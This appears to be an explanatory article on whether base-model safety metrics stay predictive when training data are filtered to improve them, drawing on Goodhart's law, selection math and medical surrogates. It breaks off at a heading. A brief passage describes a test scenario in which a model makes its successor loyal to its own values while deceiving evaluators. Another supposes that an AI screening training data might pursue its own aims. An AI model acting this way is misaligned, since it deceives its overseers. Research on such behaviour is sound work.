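# Whether base-model safety metrics still predict behavior once training data are chosen to improve them

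## Base-model safety metrics and how they come to guide data selection

A base-model safety metric is a score for how toxic, harmful or misaligned a language model is before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. Researchers use such scores to guess how the finished assistant will behave. Developers can also use them to choose training data, dropping pages that seem to make the score worse and adding pages that make it better. But a score that predicts behavior well across existing models may predict it poorly once developers have chosen training data to improve that score.

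### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller, more selective mixture of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. It can complete a half-written news story, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both.

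Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Post-training can use far less data than the earlier stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They then used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, which is less than 1% of the earlier total. Finally, they used 270,000 pairs of answers for preference optimization.

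Cost is one reason to measure safety before post-training, since a developer who discovers a problem with the data only at the end has already paid for the run. Each of those fairly small base models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-center chip. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times as much text as each of those models.

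Post-training can also hide differences that come back later. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that models with very different pretraining data all complied with almost no harmful requests after safety tuning, but their compliance rates diverged again after a little extra training on math problems. If that is typical, testing the assistant on the day of release misses differences that testing the base model might catch. The base-model score is still useful only if it predicts how the finished model behaves, since that is the outcome people care about.

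### What the metrics measure

One long-standing metric scores the toxicity of text a model writes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The model writes 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scores each continuation by estimating the probability that it is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

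Write $t(y_{j,i})$ for the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $j$, with $N$ prompts in all. The expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the worst score among the 25 continuations:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le i\le 25} t(y_{j,i})$$

The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5:

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le i\le 25} t(y_{j,i})\ge 0.5\right]$$

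If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.8, the prompt contributes 0.8 to the first average and counts as toxic in the second.

Both numbers describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they are well above what a typical continuation would score. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach that figure by writing something toxic in only 2.6% of its continuations. Scores from different sample sizes are not comparable, because the worst score rises with the number of continuations. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. The five base models that Gehman and colleagues tested had fairly similar toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts, from 0.44 to 0.60.

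The classifier's score is itself a proxy for what readers would think. Three of the researchers compared it with their own judgments. They agreed with it 88% of the time on 100 human-written documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on 100 continuations by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65. The proxy is therefore weaker on machine-written text, which is the only kind the metric scores. *TriEval* (2026) adds that Perspective API is an outside service that can change between versions, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

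Other metrics measure a model's choices instead of its wording. Tice and colleagues had an AI model write 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and they report how often the model under test picks the misaligned one. In one scenario, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values while evaluators believe otherwise.

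A third approach deals with harmful requests. A base model may not treat such a request as a request, so asking it directly tests little. Maini and colleagues instead rewrote existing sets of harmful requests as unfinished text and counted how often the model continued with harmful content. For example, a request for help forging a passport might become a page that breaks off in the middle of the first step. Their ordinary base model continued 44% of these prompts with harmful content, and their safety-pretrained model 11%. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on three finished models and got rates near zero for all of them, so the test hardly distinguishes between models at that stage.

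The simplest way to test whether one of these scores predicts an assistant's behavior is to score existing base models, measure the behavior of the assistant built from each, and check whether the two are correlated. This is called observational validation. If thirty base models showed a strong correlation, someone choosing among them, or among others made in much the same way, could reasonably rely on the score. But the thirty differ in many respects, including size, data sources and the effort their makers put into post-training. A company that cleans its pretraining data thoroughly probably also takes more trouble over its refusal examples. The correlation reflects all of these differences together, while a data filter changes only one of them.

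### How a score becomes a target

A safety metric can become a training target without anyone intending to game it. This happens most directly when the same classifier scores the model and filters its training documents. Gehman and colleagues did this in the same work that introduced their metric. They used Perspective API to select non-toxic documents from a pool of about 150,000, continued GPT-2's pretraining on them, and then measured the model with Perspective API. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 0.77.

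The training data clearly affect the metric, but when the same classifier filters the data and scores the model's output, its mistakes enter twice. Toxic text that it wrongly passes stays in the training data, and when the model writes something similar, the classifier passes that as well. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in African American English. A filter would remove harmless text of that kind, and its absence from the model's output would then count as an improvement. It is easy to use a classifier in both roles because toxicity filters are so common. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) already listed them as a usual step after quality filtering and deduplication.

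A developer can also write or choose documents to match the test items. For each of 2,671 of their test scenarios, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, to check whether any effect carries over. The match is looser in the work of Maini and colleagues, who started from harmful web pages rather than test questions. They turned the pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests on topics such as hacking, fraud and harassment, which are much the same topics that tests of harmful requests cover. In either case, a better score could mean that the model behaves better or that it has become familiar with the test material, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

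A developer can also use a safety metric to select data without test items or a classifier, by training several models on different mixtures and keeping the mixture with the best score. Maini and colleagues compared five mixtures, with attack success rates from 43.8% down to 20.0%, and tried three rates of inserting a warning tag into unsafe text before settling on 5%. They measured these scores after further fine-tuning, which is closer to the outcome than a base-model score would be. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored base models as well as others, and compared adding safety data from the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, and never. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models. With a decoding method that steers away from text the model associates with the warning tag,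 starting at the beginning was best. The decoding method used in testing can therefore change which data a developer keeps.

These routes can vary in selection strength, which is how strongly they shape the training data. One way to measure it is the fraction of documents that a filter discards. Keeping only the cleanest tenth of documents is much stronger selection than discarding one in two hundred, even if both use the same classifier.

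### Goodhart's law and the question

The British economist Charles Goodhart met the same problem in monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England, where Goodhart worked, estimated an apparently stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest, broad money grew far faster than the relation implied, and within a couple of years the relation no longer held. Critics blamed loose policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to banks behaving differently under the new rules. The equivalent relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, remained stable.

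Goodhart wrote in 1975, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give this as the original form and note that people have since read it much more widely. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is blunter than Goodhart's wording, which describes a tendency and concerns a relation between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that these regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data.

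Observational validation produces a regularity of just this sort. Let $M$ be the safety metric and $Y$ the outcome, both written as rates of bad behavior, and let $b$ be the slope between them across existing models. A data intervention (removing, reweighting or adding documents) changes the metric by $\Delta M$ and the outcome by $\Delta Y$. The ratio of the two is the retained effect:

$$R = \frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta M}$$

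The metric still predicts the outcome under data selection if $R$ is close to $b$. Suppose that among existing models, a metric ten points lower goes with an outcome six points lower, so $b = 0.6$. A developer then filters the training data, and the metric falls by ten points. If the outcome falls by six points, the relation still holds after filtering. If it falls by only one, $R$ is 0.1, and most of the improvement that $b$ predicted did not appear in the outcome. If the outcome gets worse, $R$ is negative, and choosing data to lower the metric has been counterproductive.

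Measuring $R$ requires training models with and without the intervention and giving both the same post-training. Otherwise a change in the outcome could come from either stage. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. If every assistant refuses every direct request, $\Delta Y$ is zero regardless of how the base model changed, but a harder test might show a difference.

### What developers report

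Some kind of filtering is now routine. Li and colleagues call it the most common safety method at the pretraining stage and cite the teams behind Meta's Llama (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen (2025). Developers differ in how much they remove. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes the small Hindi model LilMoo, reports that 498,892 of 83.6 million documents, or about 0.6%, were set aside for high toxicity scores. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers built toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity.

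For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports safety benchmarks on the released models, and the scores did not all improve. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of subtler toxic content, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 11.4 points over its predecessor. On PolyGloToxicityPrompts, which scores what the model writes in many languages, toxicity rose from 4.7 to 7.9. The toxicity of generated text is low throughout, as the developers say, but selecting data by one of these measures would not necessarily have improved the other.

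Some developers filter for a different purpose, to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this with text related to biological threats, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites OpenAI for the same general approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering against misalignment as a separate direction, though it speculates that its results would extend there. The two aims call for different measures because a model's knowledge of a fact depends fairly directly on whether the fact was in its training data, while good behavior depends on much else as well.

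Reflection AI removed sexual and other not-safe-for-work content from Beam's pretraining data, along with sensitive personal information, and plans more tailored detection of individual harms. It leads its safety results with the finished model's rates of refusing or redirecting harmful requests (88.9%) and complying with harmless ones (81.5%). Safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also contributed to these results, so we can't tell from them how much the filter helped. *Olmo 3* (2025) also evaluates safety on finished models, but uses six benchmarks during development and holds back four. If a model did much better on the six than on comparable held-back tests, that would be a reason to suspect that development choices had been fitted to the six.

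## Theory of why a correlation can fail when data are selected on it

A safety metric can become less predictive of the outcome when developers fit their choices to a particular set of tests, but also for other reasons that require different checks. If the metric measures the outcome noisily, selecting data on it still helps, though by less than the scores suggest. Selecting on the metric may not improve the outcome at all if the two are correlated only because careful companies do well on both.

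Let $M$ be the safety metric, oriented so that higher is better, which simplifies the algebra. A lower toxicity rate, for example, means a higher $M$. Papers on Goodhart's law use $G$ for the goal that a proxy stands in for, which for a base-model metric is the outcome $Y$.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures into four forms. The most basic is regressional Goodhart, which comes from selecting on any proxy that contains error. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores web pages with some random error, and a developer keeps the 10% with the cleanest scores. Those pages are cleaner than average, but not as clean as they look, because many were selected partly because the error made their scores too clean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' rule to discount them.

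Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a metric into a range where nobody has checked its relation to behavior. For example, base models trained on 2% toxic data might make safer assistants than models trained on 4% toxic data, but 0% might not be safer still, because a model that has never seen an insult may be bad at recognizing one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The true relation may be a curve that looks straight over the observed range, or the relation may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

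In causal Goodhart, intervening on a system breaks the correlation between the metric and the goal. Suppose clean data correlate with safe assistants only because the careful companies that filter their data also write good refusal examples. A less careful company that copies the filter would then get clean data but not a safer assistant. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version in which someone changes the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Adding training documents so close to the test items that the model learns only those items would be a similar case.

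Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with its own goals, who responds to how people use the proxy. The usual example is a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. This form fits data selection least well, because web pages don't change in response to a filter and few of their authors know or care how a developer's toxicity classifier will score them. But a vendor paid for each document that passes a filter has a reason to learn what the filter accepts, and someone trying to poison the training data would write pages to get through it. A capable AI model that writes or screens training documents might also have aims of its own. Most filtering involves no such opponent, but it can still fail through the other forms of Goodhart.

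Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection, which is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures, from intervention, which can also produce causal failures. Data filtering involves both, because it selects among existing documents and intervenes on the model by changing its training data. Choosing among finished base models involves only selection, so observational validation supports that choice better than it supports the choice of a filter.

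### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose a developer can choose among a large number of data mixtures, and the metric for each is

$$M = G + \text{error}$$

The goal and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and its correlation with the goal is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Half of the variation in $M$ comes from $G$, so the best estimate of $G$ is half of $M$:

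$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\,m = \frac{m}{2}$$

A mixture three standard deviations above average on the metric has $M = 4.24$. On average, half of that score (2.12) is $G$ and the other half is error.

Now suppose the developer keeps only the top 10% of mixtures by this metric. Within this group, the metric's variance drops from 2 to 0.34, while the uncertainty about $G$ at any given score stays the same, so the correlation falls to about 0.38. The average $G$ of these mixtures is still 1.24, compared with 0 for all mixtures, and stricter selection raises it further. A researcher who looked only at the selected mixtures might miss this and conclude that the metric had nearly stopped working.

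| Mixtures kept | Correlation of $M$ and $G$ among those kept | Average $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation goes to zero but the goal keeps rising. They show that it also occurs when a normally distributed error depends on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. They use "weak" for cases where the goal stalls below its maximum and "strong" for cases where it falls to its minimum.

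The slope also stays the same. However strict the cutoff, an extra point of $M$ still goes with an extra half point of $G$. The retained effect $R$ is therefore 0.5, equal to the slope $b$ that a study of existing mixtures would have found. So noise of this kind lowers the correlation without invalidating the prediction. This lends some support to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post that questions whether the original law was about regressional error.

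However, the slope depends on how much the candidates differ in $G$. Thirty base models from different companies may vary a great deal, while the mixtures that one developer tries may be much alike. If the variance of $G$ among those mixtures is only 0.25 and the error variance is still 1, the slope is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. A developer who relied on the slope of 0.5 from the thirty models would expect two and a half times the real gain.

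### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge, but a classifier might score most pages slightly wrong and a few wildly wrong. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the effect of selection when the error is heavy-tailed.

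In one of their cases, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, with density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$ for an error of size $x$ and $\beta$ above 3. As the cutoff on $M$ rises, the average goal of the candidates that pass climbs at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5, its value without selection.

This happens because $G$ can add at most 1 to the score. When the cutoff is far above 1, a candidate needs a very large error to pass, and bad candidates are nearly as likely to have one as good candidates. The candidates that pass are then close to a random sample. Normal noise doesn't have this effect, because large errors become rare so quickly that even a small increase in $G$ greatly raises the chance of passing.

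On the way down, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ becomes negative among the candidates that pass. A candidate with a low $G$ needs a larger error to pass. Under a power law, errors above a large value $x$ exceed it by $x/(\beta-2)$ on average, so candidates that need larger errors also tend to exceed the value they need by more. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to candidates with a low $G$.

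El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. If the metric's overall correlation with the goal is $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of the data than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping the top half but no fewer, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal and a power-law error, so they illustrate what can happen rather than how to set filters. When the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the metric instead becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores.

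Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions for selection by a hard cutoff, assuming the error is independent of the goal. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal returns to its unselected average if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, but rises without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit.

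If the error is independent of the goal $G$, it can erase all the gains from selection, but selection can't lower the average $G$. A candidate with a higher $G$ is at least as likely to pass the cutoff as one with a lower $G$, so the average among those that pass is never below the average of all candidates. Selection can lower the average only if the error depends on $G$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of $G$, but a heavier tail where $G$ is lower. As the cutoff on the metric $M$ rises, selection favors the worst values of $G$, and the expected $G$ of the selected candidates falls without limit.

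Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to go with small values of the goal. Stronger selection drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. A toxicity filter might have this kind of dependent error if the web contained many spam pages of repeated pleasantries, which would be worthless as training data but bland enough to get the classifier's best scores.

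Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which of these cases real proxies resemble. Reward models score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take this to suggest that the errors have light tails, but they think the errors are probably not independent of the goal.

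Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already observed a decline in practice. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and selected answers with those proxies. As selection became stronger, the larger model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection led to answers unlike those in the proxies' training data.

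Training agents on an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments.

A toxicity classifier's score is usually a probability, so its errors are bounded and the theorems about extreme cutoffs don't strictly apply. But a decline is still possible. If the 2% of pages with the best scores are all spam, a filter that keeps just those pages will keep only spam.

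### When the filter changes the wrong cause

A metric can also fail with no noise at all and very mild selection. Suppose that two independent features of a base model add up to its score, and only one of them affects the finished assistant:

$$M = S + D, \qquad Y = S$$

Here $S$ could be a tendency to behave well that lasts through post-training. $D$ could be a habit of avoiding rude words, which raises the base model's score but makes no difference after post-training. If the variance across existing models is 1 for $S$ and 0.25 for $D$, the slope $b$ is $1/1.25$, or 0.8. The correlation between $M$ and $Y$ is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, so $M$ would look like an excellent predictor of $Y$ in a validation study.

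A developer now applies a filter that raises $D$ by 2 and leaves $S$ unchanged. The metric rises by 2, so the observed slope predicts that the outcome will improve by 1.6, but the outcome doesn't change. The prediction fails completely even though the correlation is higher than the 0.71 in the noise example.

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. $S$ has arrows to both $M$ and $Y$, while $D$ has an arrow only to $M$. There is no arrow from $M$ to $Y$, because changing a score does not change the assistant. Existing models with high scores mostly have a high $S$, which is why the score predicts behavior so well among them. The filter adds an arrow to $D$, and since no path leads from $D$ to $Y$, changing $D$ does not affect $Y$.

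Other filters could raise the same metric by the same amount with quite different results.

| Change in $S$ | Change in $D$ | Change in $M$ | Change in $Y$ | Retained effect $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 1 |
| +1.6 | +0.4 | +2 | +1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +2.5 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The relation holds exactly only if the filter changes $S$ four times as much as $D$, which gives a retained effect of 0.8. If the filter changes only $S$, the outcome improves more than the slope predicts. In the last line the sign is reversed, as it seems to be in some experiments with toxic training data. All four filters produce the same score, so the developer can't tell from the score which one is in use.

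The diagram also assumes that the filter affects the outcome only through the paths drawn. A filter that removes frank medical writing along with pornography might make the assistant worse at answering health questions safely, regardless of its effect on $S$ or $D$.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Finding out whether a cancer drug prolongs life takes years, so they look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that can replace the final result. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions about a surrogate. The first is whether patients who do well on it also do well in the end, which researchers can test in any group of patients. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final result more, which takes several randomized trials to test.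 The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* says that validation should show both relationships.

Buyse and colleagues describe a case in breast cancer where a strong association among individual patients clearly did not carry over to treatments. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of those the surgeon then finds no remaining tumor. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the ones with no remaining tumor had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on how often tumors disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events. The 3% is uncertain, with a confidence interval up to 25%, because there were only 12 trials and they compared very different treatments.

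Surrogates sometimes work. In 8 trials of another kind of breast cancer treatment, with 21,480 patients, the effect on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. So there is no general reason to assume that an observed relation will fail. Researchers have to test it with treatments or, for language models, with changes to the training data.

Two of the explanations that Buyse and colleagues give have close parallels in model training. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment does, much as models from careful companies would tend to do well on both base-model metrics and later behavior. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger drugs to patients whose tumors remain. Similarly, a developer who sees a poor base-model score may add more refusal training. The finished model could then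 behave like one whose base model scored well, even if the base model's safety matters a great deal. This is another reason to keep post-training the same when measuring the retained effect.

Better post-training could also make a base-model metric less predictive. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on how long the disease went without worsening explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival when few later treatments existed. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%, and Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of effective later treatments as a possible reason. By analogy, researchers who validate a base-model metric under one post-training method may need to check it again under another.

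Improving a surrogate can even worsen the outcome it is meant to predict. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death, so the retained effect was negative.

The retained effect has a medical counterpart, the "relative effect" that Buyse and Molenberghs proposed in 1998. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list it among the methods that need only a single trial. A single ratio describes only one treatment, or one filter, and the next may work through other causes. Weir and Taylor describe how the field moved to methods that combine many trials. One of these methods estimates the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting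 any improvement in the final result. With enough filtering experiments, developers could estimate the same threshold for a safety metric. They would then also have reason not to read much into a small change in the score, where $R$ is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero.

### How strongly the data were selected

Since some failures appear only under strong selection, it helps to have a common scale for selection strength. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a distribution $Q$ before selection and $P$ after it,

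$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A hard cutoff that keeps a fraction $k$ of documents makes each remaining document $1/k$ times as common as before. This is the ratio inside the logarithm, so the divergence is $\ln(1/k)$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Keeping 22% of documents gives 1.5 nats, and keeping the cleanest tenth gives 2.3. Removing 5%, as the Apertus developers did for toxicity, gives only 0.05.

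When a developer instead trains on $n$ mixtures and keeps the one with the best score, the divergence is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.8 nats for five mixtures and 5.9 for a thousand. Researchers often treated these values as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound. If there are just two equally likely possibilities, one better than the other, picking the best of any number of draws can move the distribution by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Trying a thousand near-copies of two data recipes is therefore much weaker selection than 5.9 nats.

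The figures for documents and mixtures are not directly comparable, because a filter's 1.5 nats apply to each document. Divergences add up across independently drawn documents, so the total for a million filtered documents is 1.5 million nats. Choosing the best of a thousand random mixtures shifts the whole collection by at most 5.9 nats. Filtering individual documents therefore gives a developer far more room to select for a proxy's mistakes.

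Neither number predicts harm on its own. Gao and colleagues compared picking the best of several answers with reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence to produce both the improvement and the later decline. They point out that a change unrelated to the proxy adds divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. For picking the best of $n$ answers, they found that the true score followed

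$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

They chose this form from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted results up to 60,000. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so an amount of selection that is harmless with one proxy may be past the peak with another.

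The amount of data behind the proxy matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied proxies trained on comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Let $C$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and $p$ the chance that an answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the average gain in true quality is at most

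$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pC)\}}$$

The second limit arises because $C$ comparisons involve at most $2C$ answers. The data don't help to choose among the rest, and the best of $2C$ draws from a normal distribution is only a limited distance above average. Once $K$ passes that limit, more selection cannot raise the ceiling and may start to exploit the proxy's errors. Collecting more data raises the ceiling slowly. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

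In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Aouad and colleagues selected answers, not training documents, so the formula doesn't transfer directly. But a toxicity classifier also learns from a limited set of labeled examples, which probably restricts how much useful selection it can support.

### Two links and three ways to fail

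Most data filtering assumes that training on better-scoring documents will produce a base model with a better safety metric, and that a better metric will mean a better outcome. Experiments that filter web pages and test only the base model examine the first assumption, while studies that compare base models with their finished assistants examine the second.

Even if a document score correlates with the metric and the metric correlates with the outcome, the score may not correlate with the outcome. Suppose the first two correlations are both 0.7. If the score is related to the outcome only through the metric, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.49. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The part of the metric that the score predicts may not be the part that predicts the outcome, as with $D$ and $S$. Testing the whole chain from documents to outcome requires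 an experiment that changes the documents and measures the finished model.

If such an experiment improves the metric but not the outcome, the metric may never have predicted the outcome. With twelve models, a metric unrelated to the outcome will show a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Anyone who tries twenty such metrics should therefore expect to find about one correlation that strong by chance. Testing the metric on new models that weren't used to choose it would expose the mistake without a filtering experiment.

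Alternatively, the metric may have predicted the outcome across existing models without being on the causal path from the training data to the finished model's behavior. It would keep predicting well in new models made in the usual ways, so testing it on more of them would not reveal the problem. A retained effect that differs from the observed slope even when the filter is mild would be a sign of this problem.

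The metric may instead have predicted the outcome only under weak selection. The retained effect then starts close to the observed slope and falls as the filter becomes stricter, which resembles the decline seen with some strong quality filters. A single average can hide this decline. Suppose the first five points of improvement in the metric improve the outcome by three points, and the next five worsen it by one. Over the whole range $R$ is 0.2, which looks like a small benefit even though the stricter half of the filtering made the outcome worse.

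*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the goal. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline, but their setting is mathematically simple in a way that pretraining data are not. A developer can still train models at several filter strengths, give them all the same post-training, and see where the outcome stops improving.

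## Toxicity filtering judged by classifiers and by people

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered one collection of web text at three strengths, trained a model on each version, and had both a classifier and people judge the toxicity of the models' text. The experiment tests whether a classifier's score still predicts readers' judgment after the same classifier has been used to filter the training data. The models are small by current standards and had no post-training, so the results show how toxic readers find a base model's text, not how an assistant behaves.

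### Three filters on one dataset

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, used Perspective API to score the pages in C4, a cleaned collection of about 365 million English web pages, and removed those above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set and another on all of C4, then tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, which also scores text with Perspective API. They chose Perspective over a second available classifier for filtering because it matched the test more closely.

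| Pages removed | Pages kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Every step lowered the metric, but removing the first 15% of the pages brought more than half of the total improvement on non-toxic prompts, and removing another 63% brought the rest. Only 0.6% of C4 pages score 0.5 or higher, so the classifier had rated almost all of the removed text as probably harmless. Welbl and colleagues point out that content moderators would use a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.

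They also tried two methods that work while the model is writing. One generates up to four continuations and looks for one that the second classifier, built on the language model BERT, rates as safe. The other, called PPLM, shifts the model's internal activations away from toxic text at each step. Combining the strictest training filter with the BERT classifier reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.01. The researchers then doubted that further gains on the metric would be meaningful, and turned to human raters.

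### What the raters found

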